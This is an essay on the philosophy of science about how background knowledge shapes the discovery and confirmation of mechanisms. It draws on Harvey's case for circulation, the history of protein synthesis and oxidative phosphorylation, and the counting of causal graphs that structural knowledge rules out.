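# Background knowledge in the discovery and confirmation of mechanisms

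## Mechanisms and the knowledge brought to them

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities, arranged in a certain way, together produce some regular behaviour of a system. Examples include the heart, vessels and valves that keep blood moving, and the molecules that build proteins in a cell. Much of biology, neuroscience and medicine consists of looking for mechanisms, and investigators always start with some prior knowledge, which philosophers call background knowledge. A physiologist who asks how blood moves already knows that there are vessels, roughly where they run, and what a pulse feels like. Background knowledge affects which explanations investigators think of, which experiments they run and what they take the results to show, and it can badly mislead them when it is false.

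### The basic terms

The phenomenon is the regular behaviour that an explanation has to account for. Most of the literature starts from a definition of the mechanism behind it that the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000. Darden (2002) repeats the definition in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, where mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, such as a valve or a molecule. Activities are what the parts do, such as opening, contracting or binding. "Productive" means that each stage brings about the next without a gap, and "regular" means that the mechanism usually runs the same way under the same conditions. Some later authors drop the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once.

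The word "organized" matters most here. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a heap of sand, which has the same mass however the grains are arranged, with a mantle clock, whose parts must fit together and move in step. A list of the clock's parts therefore doesn't explain by itself how the clock tells the time.

What belongs to a mechanism also depends on the phenomenon being explained. The heart pumps blood, but it also makes noises and gives off heat. In a passage that Newman quotes in his review of *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013), Craver and Darden point out that the noises and heat do not matter to the circulation of the blood, though the heat plays a small part in keeping the body warm.

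It is fairly easy to describe a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon and much harder to find the one that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of schema, which is an abstract description with details still to fill in. A how-possibly schema describes parts and activities that might produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually-enough schema describes the ones that do, as accurately as the purpose requires. A candidate mechanism is one that could produce the phenomenon and that nobody has yet ruled out. A mechanism can therefore be a good candidate in one decade and lose that status in the next, when a new measurement rules it out.

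Investigators narrow down the candidates by observing and intervening. In an intervention, they set the state of one part to see what else changes, as when a surgeon ties off a vessel or a pharmacologist blocks a receptor. Roughly, if setting one part changes another, the first influences the second, though the exact conditions are more complicated.

### Four kinds of background knowledge

Background knowledge is whatever investigators take as known when they propose or test a hypothesis, apart from the hypothesis itself and the new data. Some of what they take as known may be wrong. Four kinds are worth distinguishing because they serve different purposes.

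Knowledge of parts concerns which entities exist in the system and what they can do. An anatomist who has never seen a valve in a vein is unlikely to propose a mechanism that uses one. Knowledge of arrangement concerns where the parts are, which ones touch, and the order and pace of events. Knowledge of influence concerns which parts can affect which others. It goes beyond arrangement, because two chambers may share an opening with a flap that lets fluid through in only one direction. All three are structural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the system is built.

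Knowledge of instruments concerns the means of observation, and an investigator with plenty of structural knowledge can still go wrong without it. The English physician William Harvey gives an example in *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628). Dissectors regularly found a lot of blood in the veins of dead animals and very little in the arteries, and Harvey thought this was probably why the ancients believed that living arteries carried only "spirits", a sort of vital air. The dissectors had observed correctly but didn't know how dying had changed the specimen. Harvey's explanation was that the lungs stop before the heart does, so blood no longer reaches the left side of the heart, but the heart keeps beating for a while and empties the arteries into the body.

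### Harvey's case for the circulation of the blood

Harvey's book is famous for a larger argument, that blood leaves the heart by the arteries, comes back by the veins and goes round again. The phenomenon to be explained was the steady supply of blood to every part of the body, and a candidate mechanism for it had existed since the second century. The Roman physician Galen taught that the liver continually makes new blood, which the veins carry out to the organs. The Scientist compares the organs to fields receiving irrigation. They use up all the blood they receive, so none returns and the scheme needs no circuit. The Blood Project's *William Harvey on the Blood* adds that some venous blood gets to the arteries by entering the right side of the heart and seeping through invisible pores in the wall between the two ventricles, the heart's pumping chambers.

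The theory was reasonable. Most of the parts it described were real, and it accounted for the fact that organs get blood. Harvey needed evidence that it could not accommodate, and he found it by multiplying his estimate of the blood the heart expels per beat by the number of beats.

Harvey had found that the left ventricle of a corpse held more than two ounces of blood. He didn't know how much of this a living heart expels at each beat, so he tried values from one drachm (an eighth of an ounce) to a full ounce, and assumed 1,000 beats in half an hour. At half an ounce a beat, the heart would expel 41 pounds 8 ounces of blood in that time, with twelve ounces to the pound. At one drachm, it would still expel 10 pounds 5 ounces. These assumptions are cautious, since 1,000 beats in half an hour is about 33 a minute, roughly half an ordinary resting pulse, and Harvey noted that some hearts make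 two, three or even four thousand. Yet the lowest estimate still comes to 500 of his pounds a day, or nearly 190 kilograms. Nobody eats and drinks even a tenth of that, so food could not supply this much blood.

Harvey anticipated the reply that bodies can turn food into fluid surprisingly fast, since a cow may give seven gallons of milk a day. He answered that the heart moves as much in an hour or two. He also claimed that the heart's output in half an hour exceeds all the blood in the body, whichever figure one assumes for the output per beat. This is false for an adult human at one drachm a beat, since the output would be just under four kilograms and the body holds about five litres of blood. But his argument doesn't need this claim, because the comparison with food is enough to rule out Galen's candidate.

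In the middle of his calculation, Harvey mentions the valves at the root of the aorta, the great artery that leaves the heart. The portions of blood add up only because these valves close behind each one. Without valves, each beat might push half an ounce out and draw the same half ounce back in, and a thousand beats would move no more blood than one. This was a serious possibility, since an old Greek idea held that blood moves to and fro like the tides. Harvey therefore needed knowledge of influence to turn a count of heartbeats into a quantity of blood. His calculation also relies on knowledge of instruments, because it assumes that a dead ventricle is a fair guide to the capacity of a living one.

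Harvey's calculation shows that blood must return to the heart, but not by what route. To investigate the route, he used an intervention that anyone could repeat on an arm.

He tied a band above the elbow as tightly as the man could bear. The pulse at the wrist disappeared, and the artery just above the band swelled and throbbed. The hand slowly cooled, but it kept its colour and did not swell. Then he slackened the band to the tightness that surgeons used for bloodletting. The hand flushed at once, its veins stood out in knots, and within ten or twelve beats it was gorged with blood. When he took the band off, the veins collapsed and the hand went back to normal.

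To someone who knows nothing about the inside of an arm, it is just strange that a looser band causes more swelling. According to the existing explanations, a band "draws" blood to the limb through heat, pain or a vacuum. Harvey objected that the hand swells without any heat or pain, and that nothing swells on the shoulder side of the band, where pain ought to draw blood just as well.

Anatomy explains how a band around the arm affects blood flow to the hand. The main arteries of the arm lie deeper than the veins near the skin, and the blood in them is under much higher pressure, so a band that presses from outside flattens the veins first. A tight band closes both sets of vessels, and no blood enters or leaves the hand. A looser band closes only the veins, so blood enters the hand but can't leave. It follows that blood enters the limb through the arteries and leaves through the veins.

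This conclusion depends on what the observer already believes about how the vessels are arranged. A physician who believed that the arteries run just under the skin and the veins run deep could tie the same two bands, see exactly the same things happen, and conclude the opposite. On his view, the looser band would have closed the arteries and left the veins open, so the blood in the swollen hand must have come in through the veins, which is the direction Galen taught.

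Harvey sorted the bands by touch, and his chapter on them never mentions depth. He counted a band as tight if he could feel no pulse beyond it, and as medium if the wrist still beat. This test would have corrected the imaginary physician, because a pulse in the wrist below the looser band means that the arteries are open, wherever they lie. The pulse is the evidence that the looser band leaves the arteries open, and their depth helps to explain why.

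Reading the pulse in this way takes knowledge of instruments, with a fingertip as the instrument, and in 1628 that knowledge was in dispute. Galen held that a pulsing power spreads from the heart along the walls of the arteries. If he was right, a pulse at the wrist need not mean that any blood is getting through. Harvey had argued at the start of the book that the push of the blood widens the artery, because a cut artery spurts in jets and each jet comes as the artery widens. Without that earlier argument, the experiment with the bands would have been much less convincing.

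Harvey's last piece of evidence came from the valves in the veins. His teacher, the anatomist Hieronymus Fabricius, had already described these small flaps. Anatomists knew where the valves were but misunderstood their function. The accepted explanation was that the valves stop blood from sinking under its own weight into the lower body, which fits a scheme in which veins carry blood outwards.

Harvey first argued against this reading from the arrangement of the valves. In the veins of the neck they point downwards, so they stop blood from rising rather than sinking. Dogs and oxen have valves where an upright posture could make no difference. The only consistent pattern is that the valves face the heart. He then tested the valves' influence on blood flow directly. When he pushed a probe from a large vein towards its branches, it stuck almost immediately, but it slid through easily in the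 other direction. On a living arm, with the veins swollen below a band, he held one finger on a vein and with another stroked the blood upwards past the next valve. The emptied stretch stayed empty until he lifted the lower finger, and then it filled from below.

Harvey could not show how blood crosses from the smallest arteries to the smallest veins. He wrote that it passes through direct junctions between the vessels, through pores in the flesh, or both. This is slightly awkward, because Galen's scheme also relied on pores that nobody had seen. Galen had a reason to propose them too, since the blood in the arteries had to come from somewhere. But blood had another route to the left side of the heart, through the lungs. Once Harvey had shown that blood enters a limb through the arteries and leaves through the veins, there was no such alternative to his crossing.

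Harvey inferred that blood crosses from the arteries to the veins, but his text leaves open what form the crossing takes. *William Harvey and Capillaries* notes that popular accounts credit him with more, celebrating him for deducing the circuit without being able to observe the capillaries, the fine vessels that close it. Marcello Malpighi saw capillaries in the lungs of frogs in 1661, four years after Harvey died. Harvey's 1628 book therefore describes the actual mechanism as far as the blood's route is concerned, but offers two possible mechanisms for the crossing.

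Harvey also told his readers how the idea had come to him, and he listed much the same facts as in the proof. He had been thinking about the size of the vessels, the structure of the valves and the amount of blood that passes through the heart. He could not see how food could supply so much blood without the veins running dry and the arteries bursting, so he began to wonder whether the blood moves in a circle. Many twentieth-century philosophers would have left that passage to psychologists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains, they regarded having a new idea as a leap of intuition that follows no rules, and thought that philosophy could set standards only for justifying the idea afterwards. Students of mechanisms mostly reject that division, because knowledge of a system that rules out some mechanisms also suggests others. Darden therefore treats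 what scientists know or conjecture as a constraint on every stage of discovery, from constructing a hypothesis to testing and revising it.

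## How structural knowledge produces candidate mechanisms

A scientist who knows the parts of a system still has to work out what they do together. Philosophers have described several strategies for this, mostly by studying well-documented cases in biology. Each strategy extends something known about the system, or a similar one, to the part of the mechanism that nobody has seen yet. This often works well, but it also led biochemists to spend much of the 1950s and 1960s looking for a chemical compound that does not exist.

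### Decomposition and localisation

*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies that scientists use together, decomposition and localisation. Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system into simpler parts, from functional decomposition, which divides what the system does into simpler tasks. Localisation assigns the tasks to the parts. Anyone with a list of parts and a list of tasks already has hypotheses to consider, because every way of matching the two lists is a claim about how the system works.

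Zednik illustrates this with the way mammals see edges. In studies published in 1959 and 1968, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and macaques. They sorted the cells into types by the patterns of light that made them respond, which gave them a list of parts. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth started from the task. In 1980 they showed that a system can find edges by blurring an image slightly and locating the places where brightness changes most steeply. They also showed that neighbouring cells with opposite response patterns, wired so that both have to be active, could detect one such place, and that a row of these pairs could detect a whole edge. The known cells could therefore detect edges in this way, which made the proposal a good candidate mechanism.

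Bechtel and Richardson knew that this kind of matching can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their book as organised around a flowchart of choices, with "exit ramps" for when an assumption turns out to be false. Researchers begin with a rough description of the phenomenon and assume that something inside the system is responsible for it. If the environment controls the phenomenon instead, taking the system apart won't explain it, and they have to look outside the system.

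If the cause does lie inside, the simplest guess is that one part does everything. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, gives the example of the surgeon Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to a single area at the front of the brain. Bechtel thinks it is useful to start with such a crude account because new evidence can quickly show what is wrong with it. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. He no longer assumed that a single part was responsible, but he still assumed that each area passes its results forward to the next.

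Researchers give up that assumption too when they find feedback. Bechtel cites a 1991 map of the macaque visual system by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen, which shows 32 areas and roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of those possible. Most of the connections run both ways. Different areas still seem to specialise in colour, shape or movement, so researchers can still localise functions, but nobody can explain what one area does without mentioning the others. In the last case, researchers conclude that the parts have no separate tasks at all. They may also find along the way that they described the phenomenon badly and need to start again.

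Herbert Simon explained why we should expect a system to have parts with their own tasks by imagining two watchmakers whom customers keep interrupting. One builds small units and then joins them, so an interruption makes him lose only the unit he is working on, while the other builds each watch in one go and has to start again every time. Simon thought that evolution would favour building from units for similar reasons, and that we should therefore expect living things to be "nearly decomposable", with stronger interactions within parts than between them.

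White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that this is the wrong property to look for in biochemical pathways, the chains of reactions inside a cell. Biochemists usually purify the parts of a pathway, study them separately and use the results to explain the whole. White argues that this method works only if the parts obey the same causal laws in the pathway as they do in isolation. Two enzymes may interact strongly without undermining this method, provided that each still responds to its surroundings as it did in the test tube. White thinks that these laws often depend heavily on context, so biochemists may often not be justified in using it.

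Researchers can give up on decomposition and localisation without giving up on mechanisms, though some philosophers have assumed otherwise. Zednik's counterexample is a 2010 study by Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery of how a small worm steers towards a chemical. Earlier experiments had identified some of the sensory and motor neurons involved, but not how signals pass between them. Izquierdo and Lockery put a simplified circuit with those neurons into a simulated worm. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the best performers, to find connection strengths that made the worm steer. The program produced possible mechanisms without anyone first deciding which task each connection performs. Structural knowledge determined which neurons went into the circuit.

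### Schemas, modules and chains

Darden describes three further strategies, which better explain where the idea for a particular mechanism might come from. The first is to fill in a schema. Her example is selection, in which a process produces variants, the surroundings test them, and the variants that pass benefit. If the variants are finches with different beaks and the test is a drought that leaves only hard seeds, the result is natural selection for stout beaks. Immunologists filled in the same schema with their theory of clonal selection, in which the body makes many kinds of antibody-producing cells and an infection causes the kinds that fit the invader to multiply.

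Scientists seem to borrow most of their schemas from their own field or a neighbouring one. Darden cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who studied molecular biology laboratories at work and found that researchers drew analogies from these nearby fields, and used more distant comparisons mainly to explain a point or teach new staff. Francis Crick, for example, compared the ribosome, the particle on which a cell builds proteins, to the reading head of a tape recorder. Darden knows of no evidence that this comparison helped anyone discover what ribosomes do.

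The second strategy is to assemble a mechanism from modules, which are groups of parts with a known function. A biologist knows of many types of receptors, enzymes and switches that turn genes on or off, and can try different combinations until one would produce the phenomenon. Craver and Darden think discovery usually works this way. In a passage that *Craver on mechanisms methodology* quotes, they write that "most episodes of mechanism discovery play out within the space of known mechanism types", and that an occasional Harvey or Darwin introduces something new.

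The third strategy starts from one known stage and reasons forward to what could come next, or backward to what must have come before, without needing a schema or a module. *The Product Guides the Process* (Darden, Pal and colleagues, 2017) describes the clues for each direction. A scientist reasoning forward looks for properties that make some activity possible. Each base in DNA, for instance, has a shape and a pattern of weak charges that let it bond with one particular partner. When James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, they saw at once that the two strands could separate and a new partner strand could form along each. A scientist reasoning backward looks for traces that an activity leaves behind. Weakly bonded molecules, for example, are evidence of an earlier attraction between charges.

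Darden, Kundu and colleagues built these ideas into a web tool called MecCog (*Harnessing formal concepts of biological mechanism to analyze human disease*, 2018). The user starts with a genetic variant and a disease, and fills in the steps between them. The steps run through stages such as RNA, protein, cell and organ, and at each stage the tool offers a short menu of likely changes. The menu for the DNA stage, for example, lists four, including the replacement of a single base and the loss or insertion of a stretch of DNA. The user draws a black oval to mark where nobody knows how one change leads to the next.

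One of their diagrams concerns a variant that raises the risk of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The variant alters a protein that signals to cells by attaching to a receptor. One study found that the altered protein attaches less firmly, while another found that it attaches as firmly as usual but that there is less of it in the blood. Either way, fewer receptors have the protein attached, so the later steps are the same. It is less clear whether the weaker signal then mainly affects immune cells or the healing of the gut wall. Darden and her co-authors recommend working on this question before the disagreement between the two studies, because the answer changes how the variant fits into the disease as a whole. The diagram therefore helps researchers choose experiments as well as propose mechanisms.

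### How two groups worked out protein synthesis

All three of Darden's strategies fit the history of protein synthesis, her main example. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and in the early 1950s biologists did not know how cells assemble these chains. Two groups worked on the problem from opposite ends.

The biochemists Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland started from the finished protein. They knew that strong chemical bonds hold its amino acids together and that forming such bonds takes energy. Biochemists already had a schema for such reactions, in which the starting materials take up energy and form a high-energy intermediate, a short-lived compound that then turns into the product. Enzymes speed up each step. Zamecnik and Hoagland therefore expected the amino acids to take some high-energy form just before joining the chain. They looked for this form and isolated it, and Hoagland published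 the mechanism in 1955.

To their surprise, the intermediate was associated with RNA, a nucleic acid chemically similar to DNA. The schema had places for starting materials, energy, enzymes and products, but RNA fit none of them. This was because the schema could explain only how a cell joins one amino acid to another. A particular protein also needs its amino acids in a particular order, and nothing in an ordinary synthesis reaction determines that order.

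Molecular biologists were working forward from DNA, and the obvious thing for them to explain was order. In 1952 Watson sketched a mechanism in which RNA carries the pattern of bases from the DNA to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Biologists could infer from the cell's structure that some such step was necessary, because DNA stays in the nucleus and the machinery that builds proteins is outside it. Watson's sketch left most of the RNA stage blank, and later work filled it in with three kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA carries the sequence, transfer RNA brings the amino acids, and RNA in the ribosome helps to hold everything in position. By about 1970 biologists had worked out the details and could use protein synthesis as a module in explaining other things.

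Darden says that the two groups met in the middle. I think neither could easily have got there alone. Base pairing accounts for the order of the amino acids but does not supply the energy to join them, while the biochemists' schema accounted for the energy but not the order. The link with RNA came from experiments. Reasoning backward from the protein had led Zamecnik and Hoagland to look for an intermediate, but gave them no reason to expect RNA with it.

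Many discoveries in biology begin with an unexpected result of this sort. *The discovery of archaea* (Fry, 2024) describes how Carl Woese set out to classify bacteria by comparing their ribosomal RNA and found an anomaly that led him to a third major branch of life. Even here background knowledge plays a part, since a result is anomalous only to someone who expected something else. The RNA in Zamecnik and Hoagland's preparation stood out because their schema had no role for it.

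### Reverse transcriptase as a new module

The textbook outline of protein synthesis runs from DNA to RNA to protein. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. Darden uses this example to show that a new module can lead to a group of new hypotheses, in this case mechanisms in which events elsewhere in the cell or body feed back into the DNA.

One of these turned out to be real. Retroviruses carry their genes as RNA and use the enzyme to copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect.

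A second, more ambitious hypothesis came from John Cairns and his colleagues, who reported in 1988 that the bacterium *E. coli* seemed to produce certain mutations more often when they were useful. On the usual Darwinian view, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then preserves the useful ones. Cairns's group suggested that the bacterium might make varied RNA copies of a gene, somehow monitor which copy worked, and use reverse transcriptase to write that one into its DNA. Nobody found out how the monitoring could work, and later experiments showed that reverse transcriptase plays no part in the phenomenon.

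Edward Steele and his colleagues proposed a third mechanism in 1998. They suggested that viruses already present in the body pick up RNA copies of successful antibody genes and carry them to the germ cells, where reverse transcriptase adds them to the DNA that offspring inherit. Darden called this "a wild idea" in 2002 and noted that little evidence supported it.

The discovery of one enzyme suggested three mechanisms to biologists, of which one was correct, one was false and one was at best doubtful. The discovery seems to have been useful, since the correct mechanism matters a great deal and biologists had few other ideas about how acquired changes could get into the genes. But the enzyme's existence was not strong evidence for any of the three. It removed one objection to each, that no known part could do the copying, but the rest of each mechanism still had to be shown.

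### The missing intermediate in oxidative phosphorylation

The schema that helped Zamecnik and Hoagland failed badly on the problem of oxidative phosphorylation. Cells get most of their usable energy by oxidising food and storing the energy in ATP, a molecule that powers much of what a cell does. They make ATP by adding a phosphate group to a similar molecule, ADP. In animal cells most of this happens in the mitochondria, small bodies with a folded inner membrane. Proteins in that membrane release energy by passing electrons from food along a chain to oxygen. The problem was to explain how that energy gets from the electron chain to the ATP.

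Biochemists had good reason to expect a high-energy intermediate. They had already found one in the breakdown of sugar, where an oxidation step produces a compound that transfers its phosphate group directly to ADP. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that the electron transport chain works in much the same way, by forming a high-energy compound whose breakdown drives the production of ATP. Laboratories searched for the compound for years. Several announced that they had found it, but none of the claims held up.

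In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell suggested that there was no such compound. On his chemiosmotic hypothesis, the electron chain pumps protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane, where they build up on one side. The protons then flow back through an enzyme that uses their flow to make ATP, as water from behind a dam drives a turbine. Mitchell had previously studied how bacteria move substances across their membranes, so he too borrowed a type of mechanism from work he knew, but that work was in a different area.

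The membrane has a very different role in each hypothesis. If the energy passes through a chemical compound, the membrane could be just where the enzymes happen to sit, but if it passes through a difference in protons across the membrane, the membrane has to form a closed compartment, because protons would leak back through any hole. Biochemists already knew that mitochondria with damaged membranes could go on using oxygen without making ATP, and that chemicals called "uncouplers" had the same effect on intact mitochondria. Mitchell could explain uncouplers as carriers that let protons leak through the membrane, but supporters of the chemical hypothesis could reply that uncouplers broke down the intermediate compound.

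Three experiments did much to change opinion. In 1965 Mitchell and his colleague Jennifer Moyle put rat liver mitochondria in an oxygen-free solution, added a small measured amount of oxygen, and tracked the acidity with an electrode. The solution quickly became more acidic and then slowly recovered, as it should if the electron chain pushes protons out and they leak back in. This supported the first half of the hypothesis. But the proton movement might have been a side effect, with ATP synthesis driven by an intermediate that nobody had managed to isolate.

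André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe tested the second half in 1966, using spinach chloroplasts, which make ATP with energy from light and also have an electron chain in a membrane. They kept the chloroplasts in the dark, soaked them in acid until the inside became acidic, and then quickly moved them to an alkaline solution containing ADP and phosphate. The chloroplasts made ATP without light to drive the electron chain, so a difference in proton concentration across the membrane was evidently enough.

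Defenders of the intermediate had an answer to this result, although it looks close to decisive in hindsight. If the intermediate normally drives a proton pump, forcing protons backward through the pump might produce the intermediate, which would then make ATP as usual. The result also came from chloroplasts and might not hold for mitochondria.

In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius ruled out this answer with an artificial system. They made small membrane bubbles containing a light-driven proton pump from a salt-loving microbe and the ATP-making enzyme from cow heart mitochondria. When they turned on a light, the bubbles made ATP. The two components come from very different organisms, and the bubbles contained no respiratory electron chain that could have formed the supposed intermediate, so the obvious link between the components was the protons.

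*Philosophical Issues in Experimental Biology*, Brigandt's review of a 2004 book by the philosopher Marcel Weber, says that the dispute ended in 1977, the year before Mitchell received the Nobel Prize. Weber thinks it took that long because each hypothesis accounted better for some of the results, and biochemists did not agree on which results mattered most. That changed only with artificial systems whose behaviour the chemical hypothesis could not explain. Weber also argues that a formal calculation of probabilities, using plausible starting values, would have favoured Mitchell's hypothesis as early as 1966. He counts this against the calculation, because he thinks the evidence at that date was still balanced.

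I don't think it was a mistake to try the old schema first. It had worked on similar problems, and biochemists could tell from it what to look for. But failing to find the compound was only weak evidence that it didn't exist, since an unstable intermediate would be hard to isolate anyway. Bechtel and Richardson's flowchart at least marks where a researcher should consider giving up an assumption. The advice to fill in a schema doesn't, and it is hard to say how many failed attempts the biochemists should have made before stopping.

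### Whether the strategies cause discoveries

Weber also doubts that strategies like Darden's explain how scientists make discoveries. He criticizes Darden's 1991 book on Mendelian genetics, which set out strategies that geneticists could have used to reach their hypotheses. According to Fry's summary, Weber objects that the strategies do not match the history, are not sufficient for discovery, and are less general than Darden claims. Weber also dislikes the word "discovery", and argues in *Discovery* (Weber 2004) that scientists construct theories rather than find them already made.

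Brigandt gives more of the argument. Darden accepts that the historical record can't settle whether the geneticists used her strategies, and says only that they could have. Weber replies that the important question is whether scientists actually use general rules of discovery, and that this has to be shown. He then turns to a much better documented case, Hans Krebs's discovery of the urea cycle, the reactions by which the liver disposes of waste nitrogen. Weber concludes from the historian Frederic Holmes's detailed study of Krebs's laboratory notebooks that general strategies did not play an important part. An analogy may have helped Krebs, but analogies are easy to find, and he needed specific knowledge of his field to pick a useful one.

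Darden's 2002 paper makes more modest claims than the ones Weber attacks. She calls the three strategies "compiled hindsight", meaning lessons drawn from past cases, whether or not the scientists involved reasoned that way. She offers them as advice and says that the list may be incomplete and that the strategies may not help in a given case. The charge of insufficiency therefore doesn't apply to this version. The charge about history doesn't really apply either, since a chess book can recommend a good plan from a famous game even if the winner had a different plan in mind.

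But advice needs evidence of its own, and successful cases are weak evidence. Once we know the right mechanism, we can nearly always describe it as a schema with the details filled in, or as a chain of steps that someone could have followed. We would also need to know how often the same advice leads to wrong mechanisms. The history of reverse transcriptase suggests that it often does.

A strategy should count as a cause of a discovery, and not just a description of it afterwards, only if the scientist would have reached the hypothesis later or not at all without it. This is the usual standard for causes, that changing the cause would have changed the result. It is hard to show this for a single historical case, but some kinds of evidence are better than others.

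Records from before the answer was known can show that scientists use a strategy, which answers part of Weber's objection. Watson and Crick wrote in 1953 that the pairing of the bases suggested a way of copying DNA, when nobody had yet shown how cells copy it, so we know that they reasoned forward from the structure. Darden and Cook (1995) report strategies that Darden saw scientists use while she was in a laboratory. Such records don't show that the scientists would have done worse without these strategies.

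Mistakes may be even better evidence than successes that schemas guide the search for mechanisms. After a success, a schema can be invented to fit the mechanism that turned out to be right. The long search for a high-energy intermediate can't be explained in this way, because the intermediate didn't exist. Biochemists looked for it because their schema required one, and this led them away from the answer.

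People who worked on the same problem with different background knowledge proposed different hypotheses. In protein synthesis, the biochemists had a schema for making chemical bonds and the molecular biologists had the structure of DNA, and each group proposed the part of the mechanism that its own knowledge suggested. In oxidative phosphorylation, most biochemists knew about reactions in solution, while Mitchell knew about transport across membranes. In both cases, the difference in knowledge seems to have shaped the hypotheses. The general strategies can't explain why the hypotheses differed, because both sides used them, either filling in schemas or reasoning from a known stage to an unknown one.

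This supports Weber's view that discovery depends mostly on knowledge of the particular field. Brigandt agrees, arguing that the quality of a scientific inference depends much less on its general form than on the facts it relies on and the content of its concepts. On this view, Krebs could be perfectly rational without following any rule that would also be useful in geology.

The general strategies may still help. Two people with the same knowledge may differ in how well they use it, and a habit of asking what must have come just before a known stage could make a difference. To test this with knowledge held fixed, researchers could give two groups the same papers on a poorly understood disease, let only one group use the stages and menus of a tool like MecCog, and see whose proposed mechanisms do better in later experiments.

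## How much a constraint removes from the set of candidates

Structural knowledge rules out candidate mechanisms as well as suggesting them. Harvey's arithmetic ruled out Galen's scheme, but nobody had a list of the possible schemes, so nobody could say what share of them it ruled out. Statisticians and computer scientists study a simplified version of the problem in which a complete list exists. Their candidates are causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. A fixed set of variables allows only a finite number of such graphs, so we can count how many remain after each new fact.

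### Counting the graphs

With three variables, A, B and C, each pair has three possibilities: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. In two of them the arrows form a circle, and excluding those leaves 25. Four variables allow 543 graphs without circles, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than four billion billion.

Suppose an investigator knows that A happens before B and B before C. A later event can't cause an earlier one, so each pair has only two possibilities left, a forward arrow or no arrow. Three variables therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs. Five variables in a known order have ten pairs, so they allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs.

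The time order removes about two thirds of the graphs on three variables and over 96 per cent of those on five, but the 1,024 graphs that remain on five variables are still a lot. An investigator who could halve the candidates with each yes-or-no question would need about 15 questions to get from 29,281 graphs down to one, and 10 to get from 1,024 down to one. The time order therefore saves about 5 of the 15 questions, or a third.

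Knowing much less than the full time order can sometimes remove as many graphs. The full time order leaves 8 of the 25 graphs on three variables. Knowing only that A directly causes B also leaves 8, though not the same 8. Knowing only that A and C have no direct link leaves 9.

### What observation can settle

Investigators also remove graphs by looking for independence in their data. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if knowing one doesn't help predict the other once you know the third.

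*Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary study of children in which parental education affects screen time, and screen time affects sleep. Parental education therefore helps to predict how a child sleeps. But it doesn't help further among children with the same screen time, because it affects sleep only through screen time.

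Call these variables A, B and C, and suppose an investigator who doesn't know the true graph finds the same pattern: every pair is related, but A and C are independent given B. Three graphs could produce this pattern. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both A and C. These graphs form an equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that an investigator can't tell apart using the available data. Adding more children to the study wouldn't help, since all three graphs imply the same independences.

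The only other arrangement that links A to B and B to C without linking A to C is a collider, in which A and C both cause B. It produces the opposite pattern, because A and C start out independent and usually become related once we hold B fixed. If breastfeeding and good sleep both improve a child's well-being, for instance, then among children who are doing equally well, the poor sleepers are more likely to have been breastfed. Colliders are important in this field because investigators can recognise them from observation alone.

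The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. The graph without any arrows is alone in its class, and so is each of the three colliders. Each of the other 21 graphs shares its class with one, two or five others. Even perfect observational data therefore identify the true graph in only 4 of the 25 cases.

Background knowledge can narrow the candidates to a single graph. If the investigator who found the chain pattern also knows that A causes B, only the graph from A through B to C remains. If she knows instead that B causes C, two graphs remain, since B might cause A or A might cause B.

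| What the investigator knows | Graphs left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| A and C have no direct link | 9 |
| A directly causes B | 8 |
| The time order is A, B, C | 8 |
| All pairs are related, but A and C are independent given B | 3 |
| The same data, and B causes C | 2 |
| The same data, and A causes B | 1 |
| The same data, and the time order | 1 |

How much a constraint removes therefore depends on what the investigator already knows. A full time order or complete data on independence can each leave many graphs, but together they always leave exactly one. The data determine which pairs have a direct link, and the order determines which way each link points.

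### How one arrow settles others

With more variables, nobody can go through the list by hand, so investigators use programs. One of the oldest is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every pair of variables. For each pair, it then looks for a separating set, a possibly empty set of other variables whose values, once fixed, make the pair independent. If it finds one, it deletes the link and records the set.

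Next it looks for colliders. If A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, and B is not in the set that separated A from C, then B must be a collider, and both arrows point to it.

Last, it works out which other arrows follow. Christopher Meek published the rules for this step in 1995. Suppose X and Y have a link without a direction. The arrow must run from X to Y in each of these four cases:

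1. Z causes X, and Z has no link to Y. The opposite arrow would create a new collider at X, and the program has already found all the colliders.
2. X causes Z, and Z causes Y. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
3. V and Z both cause Y, both have undirected links to X, and have no link to each other. If Y caused X, then V and Z would have to cause X as well to avoid a loop, and that would create a new collider.
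4. V causes Z, Z causes Y, V and Z both have undirected links to X, and V has no link to Y. If Y caused X, avoiding loops would force Z and then V to cause X too, so V and Y would form a new collider there.

The first three rules are enough when all the arrows come from data, but the fourth is also needed when some come from background knowledge. The chain from A to C requires only the first rule. Once the investigator knows that A causes B, it follows from that rule that B causes C.

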